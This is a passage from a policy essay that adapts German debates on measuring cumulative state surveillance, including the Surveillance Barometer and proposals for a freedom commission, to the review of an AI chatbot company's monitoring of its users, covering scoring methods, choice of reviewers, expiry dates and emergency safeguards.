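In early 2024, the German government contracted the institute to try the method on the country's security laws. The team graded over 3,200 provisions and found that most were of middling severity, according to the Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany’s security laws?* (2025). Final grades ranged from 3.1 to 7.3 and averaged 5.3. Grades for safeguards varied much more, from 1.3 to 8.1, so German parliaments had evidently regulated similar powers in very different ways.

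The attempt to count actual surveillance mostly failed. heise online's *Monitoring* explains that the intelligence services gave no figures, citing secrecy, and that police software usually doesn't record which legal power an officer relied on. Kilchling and Ellebrecht add that some authorities had switched off automatic counting, partly to prevent anyone from using it to monitor employees' performance. Without figures on use, the researchers couldn't do the multiplication in step five or determine how much surveillance Germans are under.

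Airlines sent the Federal Criminal Police Office more than 424 million pieces of passenger data in 2022. heise online found that the study wrongly assumed an internet address belongs to only one connection at a time. Providers often put several customers behind the same address. Lawyers could easily make a similar technical mistake about a monitoring stack, so the assessor should have engineers check the work.

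The ranking also depended on how the researchers combined the grades. The average grade for federal powers was slightly milder than the overall average, but the federal total was more than twice those of the states because federal agencies have many more powers. An average can even fall when a parliament adds a mild new power, although surveillance has slightly increased.

In May 2026, the institute put an interactive version online. It contains 5,256 powers and reflects the law at the end of 2025, according to the Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency*. The number also depends on which statutes the researchers include and how finely they divide them, so the increase doesn't mean that Germany created 2,000 new powers in a year. Users can look up which authority may collect which data in each area of life. This list is the most useful part of the Barometer so far. The institute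 plans to add the severity grades in a second phase and figures on use in a third, but the third depends on the authorities keeping better records.

### Questions and freedoms instead of points

*HEAT*, a handbook first published in 2016 by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, sets out a method that doesn't produce a score. It lists Austria's surveillance laws, the relevant court decisions and the technology available to the authorities, then gives a long set of questions for anyone evaluating an anti-terrorism measure. How will people recognise and measure its success? Does it affect doctors, priests, lawyers or journalists? Who exactly can open the data, and can anyone foresee how many people that will be? epicenter.works hoped that EU countries would make this kind of evaluation part of lawmaking.

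Pohle considers the handbook almost too detailed in some places and sketchy in others. He also points out that it evaluates one proposed law at a time and leaves the overall account for later. The group developed its ideas further in a second handbook, published in August 2020 (epicenter.works, *netidee Call 13 Endbericht*, 2020). For a chatbot, the most useful question is probably the one about recognising success, because a company that answers it in advance can't redefine success after seeing the results.

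Pohle himself would measure freedom instead of surveillance. He objects that nobody can say what the total of all surveillance would be. As people's lives produce more data, the possible total grows and existing surveillance looks smaller. He therefore proposes a *Freiheitsbestandsanalyse*, or stocktaking of freedoms. Parliament would start with the freedoms the constitution guarantees and subtract the surveillance that affects each one. It would then have to describe how people can still use these freedoms without being watched or having reason to expect it.

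Pohle would also use these descriptions to judge when surveillance has gone too far. In his view, it has if the only freedoms parliament can describe have little to do with how people live. Examples are that the state doesn't permanently track people in places without mobile reception, or doesn't monitor all messages sent through apps that users compiled themselves. Critics can test a claim of freedom fairly easily, since they need to find only one measure that contradicts it.

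An assessor can ask a chatbot company for the same kind of description. Under the existing stack, nobody can ask the example service about a divorce without the company storing the question and holding a verified name. The company could reply that people can run an open model on their own computers, but for most users that is about as practical as compiling a messaging app. Under the candidate, most users could ask the question without showing anyone a passport, although the company would still store the text. A user would understand this difference more easily than a score. But the method gives no way to decide how much fraud would justify removing a particular freedom.

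### Objections to measuring surveillance

Felix Bieker, Benjamin Bremert and Thilo Hagendorff published a detailed critique of the overall account in 2018. Bieker and Bremert repeated its main points in FIfF-Kommunikation (2019), the magazine of a German association of computer professionals. They ask which laws the account should include when the EU, the federal government, the states and sometimes municipalities all create surveillance measures. They also ask how anyone can compare one intrusion with another, and whether the oldest or the newest law must be repealed if the total is too high.

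Their most serious objection is political. Once there is a limit, a parliament can calculate that total surveillance is still just below it, which makes all existing surveillance look acceptable even if nobody has properly justified it. Pohle shares this worry, since a parliament that wants a new power has good reason to make the total look small. A company that wants to keep its monitoring stack has the same incentive.

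In a statement to a parliamentary committee, Bremert (2021) warned that a mathematical model makes results look more comparable and objective than they can be in practice. He also criticized abstract weighing, which may overlook important facts and leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

The three critics propose that parliament should carry out a data protection impact assessment of each draft law, including its effects in combination with existing measures. Pohle replies that this is one way of producing an overall account, not an alternative to it, and that it doesn't solve the problems of comparison and of the limit. He seems right, because anyone assessing a new law alongside the old ones still has to decide how much the old ones matter.

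The Freiburg researchers accept part of the critique. In *Entwicklung eines periodischen Überwachungsbarometers für Deutschland*, Poscher and Kilchling doubt that legal scholars alone can define a fixed limit. They want to compare levels of surveillance between places and over time, and say a large increase might then need to be justified. Poscher, who leads the project, told a Bundestag committee in 2021 that the overall figure was a simplification, but that anyone could break it down into the underlying data and investigate whatever looked wrong.

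Dropping the fixed limit largely answers the worry that it would certify everything below it, but doesn't fully address Bremert's point about objectivity, because a comparison between two years also depends on the weights. The Barometer covers only burdens, so it can't show whether the surveillance was worth it.

Another limitation, which matters more for chatbots, is that the Barometer can't describe the burden on an individual or a particular group, as Poscher, Kilchling and Landerer (2022) acknowledge in *Überwachungsbarometer für Deutschland*. For example, an evaluation of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office found one case with 426 separate covert measures, which would hardly affect a national index.

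### Scoring the example service

Scoring the example service once is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on how the assessor combines the scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assessor rates the severity of the classifier at 2, logging at 4, account-level analysis at 5 and the identity check at 6.

If all four layers apply to everyone, every user's total is 17. But many companies check the identity of only some users, so suppose that the example service now checks 2% of them, or 200,000 people. The average total is then:

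2 + 4 + 5 + 0.02 × 6 = 11.12

The average burden is 11.12, but the 9.8 million unverified users each bear 11 and the 200,000 verified users, who had to show a passport, each bear 17. If the company dropped the identity check, everyone would bear 11. That would be a 35% drop for verified users but only about a 1% drop in the average, so an assessor who looked only at the average would conclude that the check hardly matters.

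The assessor could also combine the layers by taking the maximum, which is the severity of the worst layer that applies to a user. The argument for this is that once a company has summarised three months of someone's chats, it makes little difference that a classifier scored them too. Another option is to sum the layers and add points for interactions between them. For example, the assessor might add 2 points if the company both stores and summarises the chats, and 5 more if it attaches a verified name to them.

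| Method | Unverified user | Verified user | Average | Average without the identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 17 | 11.12 | 11 |
| Maximum | 5 | 6 | 5.02 | 5 |
| Sum plus interactions | 13 | 24 | 13.22 | 13 |

If the assessor had set a limit of 15 points per user beforehand, the stack would pass on the maximum and fail on the sum. With a limit of 20, it would also pass on the sum and fail only if the assessor counted interactions. The stack would pass on the averages in every case.

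The maximum is a poor measure of cumulative burden. A company that already checks identities could add ten more layers of severity 6 without changing a verified user's score. The sum is better, but it leaves out the nurse's file, which exists only because of the combination. The third method includes the file, but only because the assessor already knew about it and assigned it points. Those points are the assessor's opinion, not further evidence that the file is harmful.

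The Barometer's way of counting frequency would change the result again. On a simple logarithmic scale that runs from 1 for a single user to 10 for all 10 million, 200,000 users score about 7.8. Multiplying this by severity gives the identity check about 47 points, compared with 20 for the classifier, 40 for logging and 50 for account-level analysis. The identity check makes up 30% of the total instead of 1%, although the check and the number of people who face it are the same.

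### Signs of a bad assessment

A figure like 11.12 comes from four rough guesses. If each severity could reasonably be a point higher or lower, the average could be anywhere from 8.1 to 14.1, so reporting two decimal places is *false precision*. Adding the severities also treats them as measures of how much worse one intrusion is than another. An assessor may be confident that a passport check is worse than a classifier's score without having any reason to think it is exactly three times as bad.

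Another bad sign is that someone chose the weights to get the answer they wanted. This is easy to do because changing the weights can reverse the result, as it does with German data. In *Überwachungsbarometer*, a set of slides on an early version of the method, Poscher (2021) gave an order to intercept communications three times the weight of an order for traffic data. Between 2013 and 2019, interception orders fell from 22,917 to 18,225, while orders for traffic data rose from 20,923 to 27,405. The total burden fell by about 8% with Poscher's weights, but would have risen by about 4% with equal weights.

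Either set of weights might be defensible, so someone who saw both results first could pick the weights that gave the more convenient one. The assessor should fix and publish the weights before calculating any totals, then repeat the calculation with other reasonable weights. If the verdict changes, it depends on the choice of weights, and the assessor has to defend that choice in words.

Assessors also go wrong when they count missing data as zero. If the Freiburg researchers had entered zero for the intelligence services, the most secretive authorities in Germany would have appeared to do no surveillance. An inventory of a chatbot's monitoring can have the same problem, since many entries may depend on answers the company hasn't yet given. It is better to enter a range. If nobody outside the company knows how long a contractor keeps the passport scans, the severity of the identity check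 could be anything from 4 to 9, which puts a verified user's total between 15 and 20. The assessor should use the higher figure until the company answers, so that the company can't improve its score by withholding information.

### Writing the judgement

The alternative to a score is a written judgement that keeps each finding in its own unit and explains why some matter more than others. A written judgement can still fail to give reasons. FIfF-Kommunikation reports that when members of the Bundestag asked the German government in 2019 what it was doing to keep total surveillance within constitutional limits, the government replied that the legal system and the administration already ensured this. Nobody can check an answer like that. Even when both give reasons, two careful assessors may reach different conclusions from the same facts, but their readers can at least see where they disagree.

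The best use of a score is to find changes that deserve a closer look, such as a sudden rise from one year to the next under the same weights. The assessor should give the verdict in words. For the example service, with passports again required from everyone, the assessor would start with the 20 misusers whom only the existing stack catches. Suppose a replay of past cases shows that 19 of them committed advertising fraud and one committed extortion. If it also shows that the longer log exposed all 20, the passports contributed nothing to catching them.

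The company can therefore decide on the passport scans and the longer log separately. It can replace the scans with the candidate's credentials without losing any catches, so the scans fail the third question of the test and there is no trade-off to weigh. An overall score for each stack would have hidden this, because it would have weighed the scans and the longer log together against all 20 misusers.

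The remaining question is whether the safety systems should be able to search 30 days of everyone's conversations instead of seven. If half of the 20 misusers would move to another service and could still do 80% of the harm there, the longer log prevents as much harm as stopping 12 of them completely. Nearly all of that harm is advertising fraud.

The burdens on the worst-placed users and on society weigh against the longer log. If a reviewer opens the nurse's account after a mistaken flag, they can read a month of questions about her work and her marriage instead of a week's. For society, the longer log makes it harder for 10 million people to ask something sensitive without leaving a record for someone to search, even if most of them would never notice. The judgement should also give the range for deterred health questions, although that range is too wide to decide the matter.

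On these facts, the assessor could reasonably conclude that the company must change the stack. Advertisers can absorb some fraud, and preventing it doesn't justify keeping everyone's conversations searchable for a month. Extortion is more serious, so the company could keep slightly suspicious conversations for 30 days and give its safety systems access to only a week of the rest. It would have to test whether it could still catch the extortionist with these limits.

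The judgement should clearly show why someone who gives more weight to fraud might decide differently. It should also state what evidence would change the result. For example, if the replay had included one person planning a shooting who was detected only from the full month of conversations, the assessor would probably let the company keep the longer log.

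## Who should carry out the review and with what powers

If the example service's own privacy officer concludes that the passport scans should go, the company can still keep them, whereas a regulator who reaches the same conclusion may be able to order the change. Since 2020, German politicians and lawyers have argued about who should keep a surveillance overall account and what should follow from it. They had the police and intelligence services in mind, but many of their arguments also apply to an AI company.

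### The Bundestag debate

In *Freiheit und Sicherheit schützen*, Kuhle, Höferlin and colleagues (2020) proposed an overall account as an alternative to further restrictions on civil rights. They were members of parliament for the Free Democrats (FDP), a liberal party then in opposition. They also proposed a moratorium on new security laws and a *freedom commission* of independent experts.

Six experts discussed the motion in February 2021, and the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 121. Sitzung* (2021) gives their exchanges in full. Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, supported an overall account. His office had counted 121 legislative projects since 11 September 2001 that extended the security agencies' powers. He wanted an independent body to carry out the review because ministries had been evaluating their own powers. In some cases parliament had amended a law before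 the evaluation it required. In others a ministry had done two or three evaluations before an outsider looked at any part of its powers.

Markus Möstl, a law professor at Bayreuth, thought that assessing cumulative surveillance was unworkable as a legal standard. The ordinary proportionality test already requires a new measure to be necessary and reasonable given the existing ones. Going further would mean weighing everyone's freedom against everyone's security, which he did not believe lawyers could do rationally. He also saw a privacy risk. Germany divides surveillance among many agencies partly so that none of them knows everything about a citizen, and adding up what they all do to one person would require bringing that information together.

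Kelber replied that anonymous statistics would answer the most important questions. Möstl answered that statistics can't show whether a particular person is under total surveillance. Kelber seems right about the burden on society, and Möstl about the burden on an individual.

Möstl's privacy objection is much weaker for a chatbot, because one company already runs all the monitoring layers. The reviewer can also avoid opening a real user's file by creating a test account, filling it with invented questions about lethal doses and a divorce, and seeing what the layers produce.

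Another law professor, Kyrill-Alexander Schwarz of Würzburg, said that Germany's best freedom commission was the Bundestag itself. He feared that a second one would be a fig leaf and would gradually weaken parliament. Martina Renner of the Left party, who wanted stronger oversight, shared his concern about handing parliament's work to outsiders. But she also said that when she asked agencies about their surveillance, they told her that finding the answer was too much work, that it was secret, or that they kept no statistics. Kuhle added that journalists had recently asked the German states how often their investigators used spyware to intercept messages, and the figures the states supplied turned out to cover a different power.

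Besides the right to ask questions, the reviewer needs a way to make the organization under review keep records. The reviewer also needs enough technical knowledge to notice when an answer doesn't address the question.

The governing parties did not act on the motion. In follow-up questions, the FDP's parliamentary group conceded that measuring the real burden of surveillance would not be simple (FDP-Fraktion, 2021). The government replied that September that it doubted anyone could put the idea into practice beyond the existing proportionality test.

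### Starting with a list

Roßnagel, Bile and colleagues (2022), in *Zur Einführung einer Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, tried to get around this doubt by starting small. Their plan has roughly four steps:

1. List the federal laws that allow state surveillance and describe the main powers in each.
2. Add details where practicable, such as what triggers a power, how long it lasts, how many people it can reach, how it interacts with other laws and what safeguards apply.
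3. If it proves workable, sort the laws into a few classes of severity, only to show readers where to look first.
4. Later, add how often the agencies use the powers and how this affects people.

The institution that keeps the account would add every new surveillance law to it and supply the facts, which lawmakers and the public would then judge. Roßnagel and colleagues also want to record how long members of parliament had to read each bill, which would be easy to find out and revealing.

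One proposal would give the review to a permanent, independent institution that works to scientific standards, rather than to the government or parliament. The governing parties could skew the review to suit their plans, and making it compulsory could conflict with the constitutional right to introduce bills. Members of parliament, researchers and civil society groups could sit on the institution's supervisory board, although the proposal acknowledges that this could bring party politics back in.

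The plan initially excludes surveillance by private companies. The account would include the example service's chat log only to the extent that federal law required the company to keep it or gave the authorities access to it.

Germany has since partly followed this approach. The Surveillance Barometer's online list covers the first step and also includes state laws. But the Barometer is a research project, and lawmakers are free to ignore it.

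### The freedom commission

The FDP entered government with the Social Democrats and the Greens at the end of 2021. In their coalition agreement, the three parties promised an overall account, an independent evaluation of security laws and a freedom commission, but they said little about what the commission would do. In 2022 the criminal policy journal KriPoZ published a paper by the law professors Robert Esser, Mark Zöller and others on how to set up such a commission.

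Gerson (2022), in *Wunsch und Wirklichkeit einer sog. „Überwachungsgesamtrechnung“*, continues that project's work. He would have the commission produce the account and use it when advising on new laws. The commission would also choose and weight the criteria for judging surveillance powers. In his example, a power can score up to 80 points for burdens such as secrecy and duration, minus up to 40 for its benefits and legal safeguards.

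Subtracting the benefits from the burden is a mistake, because a power with 60 points of burden and 40 points deducted for benefits then scores the same as one with 20 points of burden and no benefit. Gerson's remarks on who sets the weights are more useful. To prevent rigging, the commission should choose the weights openly, say how long they will apply and provide a way to correct them. The final decision should stay with parliament or a body under democratic control.

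*Grundrechtsschonende Sicherheit* (Ahmed, Kroll and Stephanblome, 2022) sets three conditions for a useful commission. It must add something to existing oversight, have a clear mandate, and be independent, with experts from several fields. The mandate should also settle what happens to the commission's recommendations, because a commission is of little use if nobody has to respond to its advice. Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, apparently without having set up the commission.

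### Four possible reviewers

An AI company's stack could have at least four kinds of reviewer. The table compares them.

| Reviewer | Access to facts | Independence | Technical skill | Keeping detection methods secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | Weak | High | Easy |
| Data protection authority | Strong legal powers, which a company can contest | Strong | Varies, with little experience of misuse | Legal duty of confidentiality |
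| Independent auditor | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Doubtful if the company chooses and pays | High, if it hires the right people | Depends on the contract and on its other clients |
| Standing public body | Whatever its statute provides | Strong towards companies, less certain towards the government | Takes years to build | Legal duty, but it holds many companies' secrets |

The company has to do much of the work, whoever else is involved, because only its engineers can replay past cases or count how often the same people are flagged. But it has the same reason as Kelber's ministries to conclude that everything is in order.

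A data protection authority in the EU can demand the information it needs, inspect premises and ban a particular use of data. Using these powers may be slow, as British Columbia's privacy commissioner found when OpenAI went to court over an order for information. Joint review is also laborious. Kelber told the committee that his office had begun checking for additive encroachments by the security agencies, but so far only in one small area. A privacy authority might also undervalue a monitoring layer's role in preventing fraud and violence, since these are outside its remit.

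Auditors can bring in people who understand both classifiers and crime. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The usual worry is that an auditor who wants next year's contract will be lenient. If a regulator chose the auditor and the company only paid the bill, there would be much less reason to worry about this.

A standing public body could compare companies, which none of the other reviewers does routinely. If one company said it had to store every prompt, the body could ask why a rival didn't. It would also notice if several companies sent passport scans to the same contractor. Its weakness is that governments want referrals and evidence from AI companies, so a body close to the interior ministry might fault companies for too little monitoring more often than for too much.

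It is unclear whether anyone has reviewed an AI company's whole monitoring stack from the inside. A company may have done so in a data protection impact assessment, which it does not have to publish. Christakis compared five chatbots from the outside, but he could not require anyone to answer his questions.

The most workable arrangement for now is probably for the company to prepare the inventory and the figures, an auditor chosen by the regulator to test them, and the data protection authority to decide. This needs no new institution. A standing body would be better at comparing companies, and it may be worth creating once a few reviews have shown what the work involves.

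### What the reviewer may publish

Uli Grötsch, a Social Democrat, asked at the hearing why outside experts should see secret files when only nine members of the Bundestag could. Markus Löffelmann, who teaches at the federal university for public administration, thought this problem could be solved. German law already gives researchers privileged access to some data of this kind, and the account could leave out foreign intelligence.

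For an AI company, the obvious solution is two reports. The public report would give the layers of monitoring, the number of people flagged, the number of chats that staff read and the verdict. The confidential report would contain the signals and thresholds that a misuser could exploit.

It is not always clear which details a company should publish and which it should keep secret. Users have a strong interest in knowing how far back the safety systems can look, but a misuser who learns that they search only the last seven days of chats can spread out suspicious requests to avoid notice. If the company also kept a suspicion score for 30 days, it could publish the seven-day limit with much less risk, because spacing out the requests would no longer hide them. A company that wants to keep a figure secret should have to show the reviewer how somebody would misuse it and whether a change in design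 would remove the danger.

### What should follow from a bad result

Publication is the mildest consequence a review can have, but even a duty to report can meet political opposition. In Berlin, the Greens and the Left proposed a law that would have required the city's government to report to its parliament on surveillance by police and prosecutors. The Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Beschlussempfehlung* (2025) records that the interior committee voted to recommend rejecting it.

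Publishing figures can help the people doing the monitoring. Poscher told the Bundestag hearing that many Germans had feared police spyware on their phones, although the Federal Criminal Police Office had used remote searches only a handful of times in the period he studied. eucrim's *Editorial* (2025) similarly argues that missing statistics can feed public concern based on wrong assumptions. An AI company whose staff read very few chats would likewise benefit from proving that.

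But publishing figures on a monitoring measure doesn't remove it. Löffelmann pointed out that years of official reports had shown police and domestic intelligence services making practically no use of their powers to bug homes, yet the powers remained in law. Chatbot users could in theory respond to bad figures by leaving, but many have no better alternative.

A stronger option is to require a service to justify each new layer of monitoring in light of the total monitoring that would result. Roßnagel and colleagues propose that lawmakers test a new power twice, first alone and then together with all existing surveillance. If the example service wanted to add passport checks, it would have to describe what its logs and account summaries already reveal, and what would change if they were linked to a name.

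Löffelmann suggested that lawmakers should also predict how often agencies will use a new power, so that parliament can compare the prediction with what happens. This would also work well for a company, which might predict that account-level analysis will catch 100 more misusers a month and wrongly flag 19,600 more people. If the analysis catches only ten more, the company would have to explain the shortfall or switch the analysis off.

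This duty does not cover existing layers, and a company can avoid it by calling a new layer an update. The duty should therefore also apply when the company lowers a threshold for calling the police, lets new people see the data or connects two layers that it had kept separate.

Expiry dates would close the first gap. Every layer would lapse after, say, two years unless the company justified it again. Expiry should be automatic because, as Kelber's examples show, a promised evaluation is easy to postpone. All the layers should also expire on the same day. With four different dates, the reviewer would look at one layer at a time while the other three stayed in place, as in the example of the nurse's four privacy officers. Renewal could become routine, but a fresh replay of past cases would make that less likely.

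Banning a particular combination of data is more practical than setting a ceiling on total monitoring. Gerson rejects a ceiling for state surveillance, as do Roßnagel and colleagues, and shares the worry that a limit would seem to approve everything below it. A chatbot's monitoring systems also have no unit for setting one. A rule that the company may never attach a verified name to an account summary needs no unit, and an auditor can check it in an afternoon.

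The last option is to remove one layer of monitoring whenever the company adds another. In the plan by Roßnagel and colleagues, lawmakers who find that the total has become disproportionate may replace one surveillance measure with another but may not combine them. If they store everyone's phone records, for example, they may not also store records of everyone's road journeys, flights and energy use.

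If this rule were applied mechanically to a chatbot, the company could easily get around it. It could replace a weak spam classifier with passport checks, and the number of layers would stay the same. It might even keep a useless layer running so that it had one to remove later. The rule could also force the company to drop a classifier that spares users from having their conversations read at random by a person. It would be better to require the company, each time it proposes a layer, to name the existing layer that the new one could replace or explain why there isn't one.

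It seems best to combine a duty to justify additions with a common expiry date, and to make the results public. This puts the work on the company, which has the facts, and doesn't require anyone to say how much monitoring is too much in general.

### When a safeguard can't wait

The serious objection to review is that it takes time, and people may get hurt in the meantime. Möstl and Schwarz made this argument against the moratorium on security laws. They argued that the German state has a constitutional duty to protect people from attacks, and that parliament may breach it by barring itself from passing new security laws. Kelber answered that parliament could still respond to new threats during a moratorium. It would have to delay only new laws against familiar threats, until somebody had evaluated the powers already in force.

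An AI company could have a similar exception. For example, it could switch on an urgent safeguard at once if it told the reviewer within three days, and the safeguard would lapse after 90 days unless the reviewer approved it. This would be enough if somebody published a prompt that makes the chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, because the company could block the prompt that afternoon.

The exception would rightly not have covered Anthropic's 30-day storage rule of June 2026. The company introduced the rule with new models whose launch date it could choose, so there was time for a review beforehand. A reviewer could have asked in May whether business customers might hold the data themselves, the design Anthropic announced in September. The exception should apply only when outside events determine the timing, not the company's own release plans.

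Slow misuse is harder to handle, because if a company suspects an espionage campaign and has to wait three months for permission to store chats, it loses the evidence from those months. It could instead encrypt and store the chats immediately, let the reviewer hold the key, and read them only after approval. Storing them this way still carries some risk of theft or a court order, but much less than keeping a log that staff and software can search.

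An emergency layer can also do damage in ninety days. If its classifier flagged 0.1% of innocent conversations on the example service, it would flag about 580,000 innocent people in that time, assuming independent errors. A blocked answer is an annoyance, but a ban can leave someone without work, and a police visit can't be undone. The layer should therefore be able to block answers and slow accounts down, but not ban anyone or demand a passport by itself. If a human reviewer sees an imminent threat to someone's life, the company's ordinary rules on calling the police would still apply. If the layer fails its review, the company should delete the data collected under it and lift any restrictions based on that data.

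Temporary measures also tend to become permanent. The company could let an emergency layer lapse on day 90 and declare a new emergency on day 91, so the rules should forbid a second declaration on the same facts. The reviewer may also have too few staff to decide in time. Letting a useful safeguard lapse for that reason would penalize people who didn't cause the delay. One 30-day extension, with a public notice that the reviewer missed the deadline, would at least make clear who was responsible.
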